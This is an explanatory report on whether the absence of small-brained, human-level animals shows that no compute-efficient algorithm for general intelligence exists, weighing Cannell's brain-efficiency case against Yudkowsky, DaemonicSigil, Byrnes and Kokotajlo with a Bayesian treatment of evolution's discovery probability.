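# Does evolution's record show whether efficient shortcuts to intelligence exist?

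## What the question asks and what it takes to follow it

Human-like intelligence has evolved once, as far as anyone knows, in an animal with a large brain. People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) have used that fact to estimate how much computing hardware human-level intelligence needs. These estimates assume that evolution did not miss a way to produce the same intelligence with much less hardware. Forecasters disagree about whether the history of animals supports this assumption.

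The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about a fifth of the energy that the body burns at rest. Natural selection has worked on nervous systems for over 500 million years in a vast number of species. An animal that had a brain the size of a bee's and could think like a person would presumably need much less food, but nobody has found one. The animals that people usually call most intelligent have many neurons, the cells that carry signals in a nervous system. A honeybee has roughly a million, a dog about two billion, a chimpanzee about 28 billion and a human about 86 billion. Intelligence matches neuron count only loosely, because an African elephant has around 250 billion, most of them in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. But no animal with very few neurons reasons as humans do.

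No known animal combines a small brain with human-level intelligence, and the small-brain argument concludes from this that no efficient algorithm for such intelligence exists. Its strength depends on the discovery probability, q, which is the chance that evolution would have found and kept such an algorithm if one existed, and that we would see the result. This absence is strong evidence if q is close to 1, but if q is close to 0, we should expect to see no such animal whether or not the algorithm exists. Some writers think q is high, others think selection misses large gains, and others think evolution did find a simple algorithm, but one that needs a large brain.

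### What counts as a shortcut

In this report, a shortcut is an algorithm that produces human-level general intelligence with much less computation than a human brain uses, and that no biological brain implements. "General" means able to learn and reason in almost any field. "Much less" means less by a factor of at least ten, and the relevant forecasts usually involve several orders of magnitude. A better chip that runs the brain's own algorithm on less electricity is not a shortcut, because the amount of computation stays the same.

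That boundary can be hard to draw. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), the AI-safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines a circuit of 30 neurons that sends a wave of activity round a loop forever. An engineer could simulate all 30 cells and their connections, or could do the same job with far less computation by writing one line of code that computes a sine wave. This is best treated as a saving in translation, because the engineer has kept the brain's method and only rewritten it for hardware that can do arithmetic directly. That option was never available in neurons, so the absence of small-brained thinkers is not evidence about how large such savings are.

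It also matters whether a gain is downward, giving the same ability for less computation, or upward, giving more ability for the same computation. The two are equivalent for some algorithms but not for others. Volker Strassen's 1969 method for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) replaces eight multiplications with seven but requires extra additions and bookkeeping, so it is faster on large matrices and slower on small ones. A better algorithm for thinking might similarly help a great deal in a brain of 86 billion neurons and not at all in a bee's. Because a shortcut is by definition a downward gain, evidence from bees bears much more directly on shortcuts than on whether a brain-sized computer could be far cleverer than a person.

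### Short to write, cheap to run, quick to learn with

People who call intelligence "simple" can mean that its algorithm is short, that it takes little computation to run, or that it reaches a given skill from little experience. An algorithm can have any one of these properties without the others.

An exhaustive search for an intelligent program is simple to write but would take far too long to run. Suppose someone had a test that only a human-level program could pass. In principle, a few dozen lines of code could find such a program by generating every string of bits in order of length, running each as a program for a fixed time, and stopping at the first that passes. But the number of strings doubles with every added bit. If the shortest program that passes were 1,000 bits long, about the length of a 125-letter sentence in ordinary computer encoding, the search could have to try about 10³⁰¹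 candidates, and nobody expects the program to be that short. A machine that had tried 10¹⁸ candidates every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10³⁶ by now.

A giant look-up table has the opposite problem. It hardly computes anything, because it stores a ready-made answer to every possible input, but it needs far too much memory. A table of replies to every 100-word message that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who studied the brain's computing power for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had to rule out such cases in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He assumes adequate memory, but not the unrealistic amount a look-up table would need.

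Real systems fall between these extremes, and they split the properties up in an instructive way. Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), contrasts learning algorithms with what they produce. The learning algorithms rest on a few general principles, such as "things are often composed of other things", and they can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. An image classifier that comes out of such a run is horribly complicated inside, since it has to capture what trucks and dogs look like, but it can label thousands of pictures a second. Carlsmith cites figures for one such network, ResNet-152. It spends about 10¹⁰ FLOP on a picture, and its training took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many. (A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a standard computer format. It is the usual unit for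 counting computation.)

Speed of learning varies just as widely. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020; TAI stands for transformative AI) compares AI systems' training with a human lifetime, counted as the experience a person gets in about 32 years. It estimates that the language model GPT-3 had read about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and that AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, had trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. It is less clear how much of that gap is due to the algorithm. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that people can look for the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, whereas a language model's initial training mostly does not work that way. People may therefore learn faster partly because they are better taught.

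A shortcut to intelligence has to save computation, either in each second of thinking or in the total that learning takes, which is the computation per second multiplied by the seconds of experience. In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2015) asks instead about the length of the program. He leans towards the view that a simple algorithm exists, but doubts that anyone will ever find a program of a thousand lines or fewer. Even if he is right, the program could still need a warehouse of computers.

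### Outer search and lifetime learning

An adult mind is the product of an outer search and lifetime learning. The outer search designs the learner. Natural selection does this for brains, and researchers, sometimes with automated help, do it for AI. In lifetime learning, a single brain then learns from its own experience, using the learning rules that its genes set up.

Byrnes prefers to pair the genome with the code that researchers write, lifetime learning with the training run, and the adult's way of thinking with the trained model. A common analogy instead pairs evolution with the training of a neural network, because both improve something by many small changes. In Byrnes's version, engineers have taken over evolution's job. He expects them to keep it because automated search has to run its candidates very many times, which is practical for an image classifier but difficult for a learning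 algorithm that takes weeks to run.

Cotra used several biological starting points to estimate the computation needed to train a transformative AI. Starting from one human lifetime, she got a median of about 10²⁷ FLOP. Starting from all the computation that nervous systems have done since the first neurons, she got about 10⁴¹. The choice of starting point can therefore change the estimate by fourteen orders of magnitude, more than any plausible disagreement about how much computation a neuron performs would.

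A more efficient outer search is not a shortcut either. If researchers worked out the brain's algorithm in a century, they would have found it millions of times faster than natural selection did, but the algorithm might still need as much computation as a brain does.

### Figures for the brain, a lifetime and the genome

| Quantity | Working figure | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in a human brain | about 86 billion | fairly firm; older texts, Nielsen's included, round to 100 billion |
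| Synapses (connections between neurons) | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | uncertain by a factor of ten |
| Power use | about 20 watts | firm |
| Computation enough to match the brain | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, often taken as 10¹⁵ | very uncertain |
| Computation in a lifetime of learning | about 10²⁴ FLOP | at least as uncertain as the row above |
| Human genome | about 6 billion bits | firm as a count of letters |

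Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates how much computation it would take to model the brain's workings closely enough to reproduce its abilities. In a rough version of the calculation, each of the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and twice a second, which makes 10¹³ to about 10¹⁵ events a second. At one to a hundred FLOP per event, the result is roughly his range.

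Carlsmith checked this against other methods. One scales up from the computation artificial systems need to approximate the work of part of the brain, such as the retina or the visual cortex. Another sets an upper limit using the brain's energy budget and Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent. He also warned that the experts he consulted may have favoured low figures, and that a real machine would need enough memory and bandwidth.

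The most important caveat for this question is that Carlsmith's methods estimate how much compute is probably enough, not the minimum needed. The most efficient way to perform a task need not resemble the brain's way. His estimate therefore gives a baseline for measuring how much compute a shortcut would save, but it doesn't show whether any shortcut exists. Treating 10¹⁵ FLOP per second as the minimum compute for human-level thought assumes that no shortcuts exist.

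Cotra estimated the computation in a human lifetime by multiplying 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Carlsmith's central value, by a billion seconds (about 32 years), which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. Carlsmith's range gives 10²² to 10²⁶. The choice of 32 years matters much less. Byrnes remarks that the smartest 15-year-olds already program better than most adults, and using 15 years would roughly halve the figure. Cotra and Byrnes disagree far more about what the figure implies for machines. Cotra thought that training an AI would take around a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime, partly because babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language that a machine would have to learn. Byrnes expects the multiplier to fall well below one if engineers come to understand the brain's learning algorithm, for the same reason that one line of code can replace 30 simulated neurons.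 The 10²⁴ figure is a reference point, not a forecast of how much computation training an AI will take.

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, its chemical letters. Each is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. This is an upper limit on how much information about the brain the genes can hold, because the sequence has a lot of redundancy and much of it concerns other organs. The brain has more than ten thousand synapses for every bit, so the genes cannot specify its connections one by one.

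Forecasters care about shortcuts because their existence would change how much hardware human-level AI needs and how far software alone could carry AI progress. Carlsmith noted that a chip costing about $10,000 in 2020 already performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, within his range for the brain; a shortcut would allow human-level thought on much less powerful machines. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note from the research organisation Forethought, estimates how much room is left for software to improve. It assumes that a future GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, five orders of magnitude more than a human lifetime of learning. It adds another four to ten for learning more efficiently than a human does, through better data and better algorithms, and settles on about twelve in all. A companion paper, *Will AI R&D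 Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argues that once AI systems can do all of AI research, software progress on fixed hardware could plausibly keep speeding up. How far that could go depends on the room left. The first five orders of magnitude only bring machines level with the brain, so they need no shortcut. The small-brain argument casts doubt on the rest, or at least on the part that comes from better algorithms rather than better data.

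## The case that evolution would have found a shortcut

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI and the brain on the forum LessWrong, comes close to stating the small-brain argument in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023). ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself from human level to far beyond it within days.) He writes that evolution explored possible circuits for intelligence for hundreds of millions of years and kept arriving at similar solutions in distant lineages. He says AI researchers have since covered much of the same ground faster and also arrived at neural networks that learn by something close to Bayesian inference. He therefore thinks a new approach is unlikely to make AI many orders of magnitude more efficient all at once.

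Cannell is arguing against a sudden jump in AI, so he claims less than the small-brain argument does. In full, that argument runs:

1. Neural tissue is expensive, so selection favours any cheaper way of producing the same behaviour.
2. Many lineages have searched for cheaper ways, in parallel, for a very long time.
3. No known animal shows the result, which would be human-level intelligence in a small brain.
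4. So probably no shortcut exists.

### What each premise needs

David Wolpert, a physicist who works on the thermodynamics of computation, argues in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that the brain's heavy energy use is a reason to presume that evolution has made it thermodynamically efficient. This is still a presumption rather than a measurement, since he also thinks evolutionary biologists have not fully taken in what physicists now know about how much energy computing takes. It also concerns the energy used per computation, not the number of computations.

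The second premise relies on the large number of lineages. If each lineage had a 1 per cent chance of finding a shortcut, the chance that at least one would succeed is 63 per cent with 100 independent lineages and over 99.9 per cent with 1,000. But lineages are not independent, because related species inherit the same basic nervous system and differ mostly in its size and proportions. If a shortcut needed a different starting point, thousands of species with a common ancestor might amount to little more than one attempt.

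The late John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, would have accepted the first premise and rejected the second. Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, describes evolution as selecting tricks that were small enough to fit in a brain and let an animal infer a great deal. The small-brain argument relies on this kind of efficiency. But he thinks evolution has tried only a tiny, special subset of possible programs, because selection kept those that guided useful action in particular environments and did not favour exploring the rest. He expects engineers to find many others. He also denies that a master algorithm for general intelligence exists, so these would be specialised programs that someone would have to combine.

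Brain size alone is a poor guide to whether the third premise is true. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes how Eugene Dubois, the Dutch anatomist who discovered the skull of *Homo erectus* in Java, looked for a formula to estimate an animal's intelligence from its skull. He and others collected brain and body weights for decades, and one treatise covered 3,690 animals. But a bigger body needs a bigger brain just to run it, because it has more touch nerves, larger retinas and more muscle fibres. A small animal with a modest brain may therefore have more to spare for thinking than its brain weight suggests. Evidence for the premise has to come from what animals do, and its strength depends on how well people have studied their behaviour.

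### How much an absence can show

The argument is easier to assess as a calculation. This report puts it in Bayesian form and divides q into parts, which neither Cannell nor his critics do.

If no shortcut exists, we are certain to see no small-brained animal that owes its human-level intelligence to one. If a shortcut does exist, the chance of seeing none is 1 − q, where q is the discovery probability. By Bayes' theorem, the absence multiplies the odds that a shortcut exists by the ratio of these two chances:

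odds after = odds before × (1 − q)

Take someone who starts with even odds, 1 to 1. If q is 0.9, the odds fall to 0.1 to 1, which is a probability of 9 per cent. If q is 0.5, the probability falls to 33 per cent, and if q is 0.1, it falls only to 47 per cent. The starting point matters too:

| Discovery probability (q) | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
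| 0.9 | 2% | 9% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 47% | 78% |

So someone who was fairly confident for other reasons that shortcuts exist, and who thinks evolution had an even chance of revealing one, should still think one probably exists.

A high q is demanding, because three things have to go right. Evolution has to find the shortcut, meaning that the necessary mutations come together in some animal. Selection has to keep it. And the result has to be visible to us, which requires that the lineage survives or leaves traces we would recognise, and that we are in a position to observe it. In symbols:

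q = P(found) × P(kept, if found) × P(visible, if kept)

If each of the three has a probability of 0.8, q is only about 0.5. For q to reach 0.9, they have to average about 0.97. A low probability for any one of them badly weakens the argument. Later sections test all three.

The value of q also varies between shortcuts, because one could save a factor of ten and another a factor of a million. As a rough illustration using neuron counts, a tenfold saving would put a human-level mind in a brain of 8.6 billion neurons, several times as many as a dog has but far fewer than a chimpanzee has. Few lineages have ever had brains that large, so few have had the chance to find such a shortcut. A saving of 100,000 times would fit the same mind into about 860,000 neurons, slightly fewer than a honeybee has. An enormous number of insect species have had nervous systems on that scale over hundreds of millions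 of years. The larger saving would also have brought a greater benefit, and we would easily notice a bee that reasoned like a person.

But an algorithm that efficient may be much rarer, or much further from anything neurons already do, which would make evolution less likely to find it. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first is larger, and that q is 0.3 for the tenfold shortcut and 0.9 for the bee-sized one. Suppose also that we start with a 50 per cent chance that there is no shortcut, 25 per cent that the best one saves a factor of ten, and 25 per cent that it is the bee-sized one, which saves a factor of 100,000. After we account for the absence of a shortcut in evolution's record, these chances become 71, 25 and 4 per cent, so the bee-sized shortcut is much less likely than before and the tenfold one is just as likely.

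### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Cannell's reasons for thinking that evolution searched well come mostly from an earlier essay, *Brain Efficiency* (2022). He wanted to know how far machines could surpass the brain once they match it. If the brain is six orders of magnitude short of the physical limits on energy use, hardware can improve by about that much after machines reach human level. If the brain is already near those limits, machines that match it will have little room left to improve, and progress afterwards should be slower.

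Cannell starts with energy. At room temperature, Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit at about 0.02 electronvolts (eV). Cannell argues that a switch working this close to the minimum would make errors constantly, and that reliable computing takes closer to 1 eV per bit. He treats a wire, or a nerve fibre, as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that each use that much energy to pass a bit along. For all the brain's wiring, at about ten bits a second, this comes to around 1 watt. He models the signal at a synapse as a multiplication with roughly eight-bit precision, carried out by about 100,000 charged particles, and gets another 0.1 to 1 watt for all the synapses. He assumes the brain actually uses 10 watts, half the usual figure. On these numbers, the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a computer of its size.

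Cannell estimates that the brain is one or two orders of magnitude larger than it strictly needs to be, but he thinks cooling explains much of that. A brain a tenth as wide that produced the same 10 watts would have a hundredth of the surface area to lose heat through, and his formula puts its temperature at about 1,180 kelvin (roughly 900°C). That formula is for heat lost by radiation, whereas blood carries heat out of a real brain, so the result is at best a sign that smaller brains are harder to cool.

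Cannell also attributes the brain's slowness to energy limits. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, a million times slower than a computer chip's clock. A brain running at chip speed would need about 10 megawatts. With a fixed energy supply, a memory can be small and fast or huge and slow, and Cannell thinks the huge, slow one is better for an animal that has to learn from a lifetime of experience. He estimates that a person takes in about 10¹⁵ bits over a lifetime, after compression, and that the synapses can store about as much.

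Cannell is less certain about the brain's circuits. People take between a tenth of a second and a second to recognise what is in a picture. Each step from one group of neurons to the next takes about 10 milliseconds, so recognition takes between a dozen and a hundred steps, which leaves little room for a shorter chain. When researchers train artificial networks on natural images, the first layers usually come to detect the same simple features as the first visual area of the human cortex. Cannell concludes that the evidence favours efficient circuits, but admits that it is hard to make strong claims here. He also finds no evidence that the brain learns inefficiently from data, although he notes that people and machines have never learned from the same material.

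Evolution has also built similar brains repeatedly. Most vertebrates have much the same retina. Very large brains have appeared in three lineages (primates, whales and elephants), each time in animals that live more than 40 years. Cannell regards the human brain as a standard primate brain, somewhat enlarged and trained for longer. He thinks language set humans apart because it let each person learn from the experience of everyone before them. He considers this a transition that happens once.

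Primates, whales and elephants are weaker evidence than they seem, because they all inherited their cortex from a common mammalian ancestor. They show that evolution can enlarge a cortex repeatedly, but not that it arrived at the cortex's algorithm three times. Birds are a better test because they developed large forebrains separately. Cannell's own figures also fit poorly with an explanation by scale. He gives humans about 20 billion neurons in the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, and the long-finned pilot whale about 37 billion. He can answer that whales lack language, but then his measures of efficiency don't capture the feature that made the most difference.

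### The dispute over thermodynamic limits

Cannell was partly answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has long warned that AI could improve itself very fast. Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature, because neurons must pump thousands of ions back across their membranes before they can fire again.

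Cannell replied that a brain performing 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts uses about 600,000 eV for each. A millionfold improvement in energy efficiency would leave less than 1 eV, which he considers too little to read a stored value, multiply by it and write back a new one. He allowed that a reversible computer might manage it. Such a machine avoids erasing information and can therefore recover most of its energy, but he expects it to be bulky and very sensitive to noise.

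In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil disputed the physics in Cannell's analysis. Storing a bit reliably may take 1 eV, but a machine can in principle recover most of that when it erases the bit, so the unavoidable loss is near 0.02 eV. One of the papers Cannell cites makes the same point. The minimum energy for an eight-bit multiplication is then below 0.32 eV, compared with the roughly 6,000 eV that DaemonicSigil reads in Cannell's analysis. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. DaemonicSigil concluded that Cannell had presented engineering difficulties as thermodynamic limits.

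Cannell answered that he had only ever meant conventional computers, which lose the whole energy of a bit when they erase it. Everyone builds computers of this kind today, and the brain is one too. He conceded that he had sometimes left out the qualifier and should have written "limits for conventional computation". The concession matters because the claim that no known kind of machine does much better is far weaker than the claim that doing so is physically impossible, and future engineers might overturn the weaker claim.

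Byrnes disputed even the narrower claim, at least for wires. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), he notes that an ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, whereas a signal can travel reliably down a wire at about 0.7 millivolts. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage. Chips use the same voltage for both jobs because that is easy, so they lose about a million times more energy in their wires than necessary. Byrnes lists several possible solutions, such as microscopic voltage converters and mechanical switches. Some have worked in laboratories, but he does not expect them in commercial chips soon. Cannell's formula roughly matches the losses in real chips, which Byrnes attributes to coincidence. In reply, Cannell said he regretted the word "fundamental" and had meant a trade-off between energy,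 size and speed.

Yudkowsky made a simpler objection in the comments on Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023). A synapse releases about 10,000 molecules to pass on one spike and then has to take them back up, and he doubted that this could be anywhere near the limit of efficiency. Cannell said that a synapse does far more than pass on a single bit, and that an analogue device needs many particles to be precise. Yudkowsky replied that this still did not explain why the work should take 10,000 molecules. DaemonicSigil's figure for digital multiplication supports him, since it implies that precision does not have to use so much energy.

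Gietelink Oldenziel once gave a talk on Cannell's views, but by the time he announced the winners in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), he had become much more sceptical of them and thought the tile model of wires was probably invalid. His verdict carries limited weight because he describes himself as a layman and gave the prizes for new technical arguments rather than for being right. The physicist Jess Riedel had reached a similar view before the dispute began. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), he calls it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit and mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

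The critics have stronger arguments than Cannell about physical limits. But most of their objections don't refute his more modest claim that the brain makes reasonable trade-offs for a 10-watt computer built from cells.

### From efficient hardware to efficient algorithms

Even if Cannell were right about all the hardware, his physical limits concern only the energy per operation. The energy a task takes is that figure multiplied by the number of operations. Sorting a million names by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a good sorting algorithm takes about 20 million. A computer that used the least energy physics allows for each comparison would still use 25,000 times as much energy with the first method as with the second. A commenter on the prize results made the related point that a FLOP count measures what a computer delivers, but nobody can say how much thinking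 a given number of synaptic operations should produce.

*Brain Efficiency* lists software efficiency among its measures but says it does not directly address it. Cannell's notes also leave out the methods people learn for doing physics or designing algorithms. The tasks he does consider are ones that mattered to animals, such as seeing. For newer tasks like multiplying large numbers, he thinks the case that the brain's circuits are inefficient is "quite strong". Much of what people mean by human-level intelligence, including science and long chains of reasoning, is closer to these newer tasks than to the older ones.

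In the prize thread, Cannell argues that the same process optimised the brain's hardware, wiring and learning rules over the same period, so evidence that the hardware is efficient should make us think it more likely that the algorithms are too. This argument has some force. If selection cut the energy used in signalling close to a practical minimum, then energy mattered to animals for a very long time, which makes it more likely that selection would have kept an algorithm that used less energy once one appeared.

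The pressure to save energy is only weak evidence that a shortcut would have appeared. A nerve fibre can become slightly thinner or a synapse slightly smaller, and each change can save a little energy by itself. A new algorithm may need several changes that are useless until they are all in place. Yudkowsky adds that neurons are far older than whatever software makes humans generally intelligent, so the software has had less time to improve. Cannell answers that the important part, the learning machinery, is as old as neural networks themselves, and that humans only enlarged it and added language. Evolution has had half a billion years to refine the relevant algorithm if Cannell is right, but perhaps only a few million, in one small group of apes, if Yudkowsky is right.

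Cannell's other evidence about software is the success of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which he says he predicted well in advance. He treats it as a second search that reached the same answer as evolution. But he also describes deep learning as reverse engineering of the brain. To the extent that researchers copied the brain, reaching the same answer is not independent evidence that nothing better exists. In the comments on DaemonicSigil's post, a critic complained that the software case consisted of a point about vision and some remarks on current AI, with no argument about general reasoning. Cannell accepted that this part of his case was "softer and less quantitative".

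Measures of brain efficiency can miss large differences in ability. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky* asked whether animal brains are also efficient in Cannell's sense. If they are, humans still became far more capable than chimpanzees. Energy per operation doesn't capture language or accumulated culture, so someone who had only that measurement for the apes of five million years ago would have had no reason to expect some of their descendants to become so much more capable than others.

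Differences between people raise the same problem. Another commenter asked how Einstein could do so much more for physics than an average person with the same amount of hardware, unless the software varied a great deal. Cannell replied that fame exaggerates the gap. About 100 billion people have lived, and if the human design had much room for improvement, he would expect at least a few of them to have been ten or a hundred times better than the mathematician John von Neumann, but he sees no sign of anyone like that. This is decent evidence of a limit on what the human design can do. But people differ from one another only in small ways, so it is weak evidence about algorithms that work differently. It also concerns getting more ability from the same hardware, whereas a shortcut would give the same ability with less.

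The small-brain argument may not cover some shortcuts, because neurons could never have run them. Yudkowsky argues that a designer who can use a billion sequential steps per second should be able to build general intelligence with fewer total operations than a designer limited to about 100. For a shortcut of that kind, q is zero. Cannell replies that a machine that takes one step at a time leaves nearly all its circuits idle, and that successful AI systems do enormous numbers of operations in parallel, as brains do. That explains why engineers build parallel machines, but Yudkowsky's claim was about the number of operations. Cannell also lists it as a drawback of parallel algorithms that they take "somewhat more work" to do the same task. So both think sequential computation needs fewer operations, but neither calculates how many fewer for general intelligence.

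Cannell expects some improvement in software but thinks it will be limited. His argument against an overnight jump of many orders of magnitude would still hold if researchers found a tenfold or even a hundredfold shortcut, as long as it took them years.

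## The case that evolution left large gains unfound

Evolution certainly missed efficient algorithms for some tasks. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper takes most people a couple of minutes. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations in that time, while the method children learn at school needs only a few hundred. Most of the brain's activity is unrelated to the multiplication, but even if only a millionth of it were used for the task, a computer would still need over a hundred million times fewer operations.

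People who believe that evolution left large gains unfound suspect that general reasoning is at least partly like multiplication, which computers do more efficiently than brains. Cannell disagrees, and in the discussion under *Brain Efficiency* he assigns such tasks to traditional computer science. He takes artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean doing what the brain already does efficiently. A commenter objected that this settles the matter by definition. The first computers did arithmetic because brains are so bad at it that even vacuum tubes were an improvement, and "AI" came to mean whatever remained once programmers had dealt with the easy tasks. If someone found a fast algorithm, unlike any neural network, for working out physical laws from experimental data, Cannell could call that computer science too.

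The commenter then imagined an algorithm that did everything a brain does with a millionth of the computation. Cannell replied that no such algorithm probably exists, and that the burden of proof was on the commenter's side. The commenter admitted having little evidence for one, but saw little against it either, except that neither evolution nor people had found it yet. They still disagreed about how likely such an algorithm was to begin with, and how much the failure to find one should count against it.

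### Birds and planes

Forecasters who think human-level AI is far off often point to things that brains have and machines lack. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) argues that most such arguments are worthless. He imagines a sceptic in the late 1800s who says flying machines must be a long way off because nobody understands how birds soar for miles without flapping, or how they steer without crashing. That forecast would have been wrong, even though the claims about birds were true.

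Kokotajlo thinks the same is true of the brain. If human-level AI needed only a simple neural network ten times the size of his brain, trained for ten times as long, his brain would still look the way it does now. A brain that large would use ten times the energy and make birth even harder, so evolution would fit the same abilities into a smaller one by adding instincts and specialised circuits. It would also avoid a childhood ten times as long, because the young would be exposed to predators for longer. Evolution can make these refinements with almost no extra effort, since it already tests millions of individuals over millions of generations. Some of the brain's complexity may also have little to do with ability. An animal with a blank-slate brain could be very clever and still leave no descendants, because it would have no drive to reproduce.

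Kokotajlo supports the analogy with data on engines. He guessed that early aircraft most needed enough engine power for their weight, and his research assistant then collected figures for engines of the period. The ratio of power to weight improved over time, and powered flight arrived at about the point where engines matched bird muscle. He concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the plane, but not in which decade. He calls this weak evidence about AI, and would like someone to check whether other inventions with a biological counterpart followed the same pattern.

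Extra power also makes the design problem easier. An engine 100 times as powerful would not have made Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine fly, but with such engines people could have found some crude design that worked. Kokotajlo similarly expects larger neural networks and longer training to make it easier to find a design that works.

That is an argument for using more computation than the brain, whereas a shortcut would use less. Kokotajlo himself says that planes are less energy-efficient than birds and that their builders made up for it by burning more fuel. His reasons for the brain's complexity even support the small-brain argument, because they describe evolution fitting abilities into as little tissue as possible. Cannell said that he generally agreed with the essay and had half-written a similar one.

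The essay does help the other side indirectly. Evolution had to keep brains small and childhoods short, but engineers don't face those limits, so the largest brain that could evolve is a poor guide to the most intelligent machine that engineers could build. That makes large upward gains more plausible, at least if more computation and experience bring more ability. It gives no reason to expect human-level thought from a much smaller machine. In his exchange with Cannell, Kokotajlo did say he thought AGI could in principle run on a laptop if God wrote the code, but he offered no argument for it and agreed that in practice it may as well be impossible.

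The plane is also an imperfect example of engineers finding something that evolution had missed, because its design drew on birds. *brains planes blimps and algorithms* describes how the Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds, developed simple models of lift, and refined them in wind tunnels. To that extent, a plane is a bird's solution rebuilt from other materials, much as Byrnes's one line of code does the job of 30 neurons.

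Kokotajlo is open to arguments from biology, but he asks anyone who points to some property of the brain to show that AI needs it and that engineers won't get it soon after they have enough computing power. He tries this with the brain's ability to learn from little data and comes up with an argument he considers good. Jobs such as running a company offer few examples to learn from, researchers have failed for decades to make machines learn as quickly as people, and the trend suggests that somewhat larger networks won't close the gap. He still isn't convinced, because he suspects someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that planes would need a bird's energy efficiency and its control in the air. Planes didn't need the efficiency, and control turned out to be easier than it looked.

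### Biological figures as engineering estimates

Yudkowsky objects to using the brain as a yardstick at all. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) presents imaginary conversations with forecasters, beginning with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988, Moravec used knowledge of the retina to estimate that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by around 2010 and human-level AI to follow. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

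In Yudkowsky's view, Moravec had only one of the three estimates he needed. He could extrapolate how much computing power people would have, but not how much they would know about building minds or how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. The brain shows how much evolution used with its own peculiar methods, but nobody knows how much would be needed at other levels of knowledge.

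Yudkowsky illustrates this with electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that chips and neurons use energy in completely different ways. He thinks brains and AGI will use computation just as differently, and that comparing them by computation seems reasonable only because people know so little about how either turns it into thought.

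This is a good objection to reading a date off a graph, but it is a weaker objection to the small-brain argument, which relies on the whole animal record. Algorithms also carry over from brains to computers more easily than metabolisms do. A neuron cannot run on mains electricity, but networks of neurons can carry out many kinds of calculation. If an algorithm for general intelligence that needs little compute would also need few neurons, its absence from every small brain is some evidence that no such algorithm exists. For Yudkowsky to be right, the algorithm must either need little compute on a chip but many neurons in a brain, or be too hard for evolution to find.

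He has some reasons to expect the first, including the brain's slowness and its lack of precision. Accurate components can easily imitate noisy ones, but noisy components need many more resources to imitate accurate ones. Neurons could add two 16-bit numbers exactly, but they would need more synapses than a chip needs transistors. How much this matters depends on whether general reasoning benefits from exact steps, as arithmetic does, or mostly tolerates noise, as recognising a face does.

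Yudkowsky also roughly estimates that the brain's software is less than 1 per cent as efficient as the theoretical maximum, before counting any advantage from speed or precision. That would leave room for at least a hundredfold shortcut. His main reason is that biology is wasteful, particularly in complicated things that it has only recently begun to do. He also appeals to intuition, saying it would be bizarre to discover that no algorithm could use computation better than the brain does. Few people would disagree, but this would also be true if the brain were 20 per cent efficient, which would leave room for at most a fivefold saving.

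In one exchange, Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec suggests that since evolution is stupid and still produced a mind with 10¹³ operations a second, engineers with the same computing power should manage it too. Yudkowsky answers that by this logic, the supercomputers of the day should already have matched the vision and agility of spiders. The reply is fair, but the supercomputers' failure to do so also suggests that evolution's algorithms for old tasks like seeing and moving were hard to beat. The best hope for a large shortcut would then be in the parts of thinking that evolved more recently.

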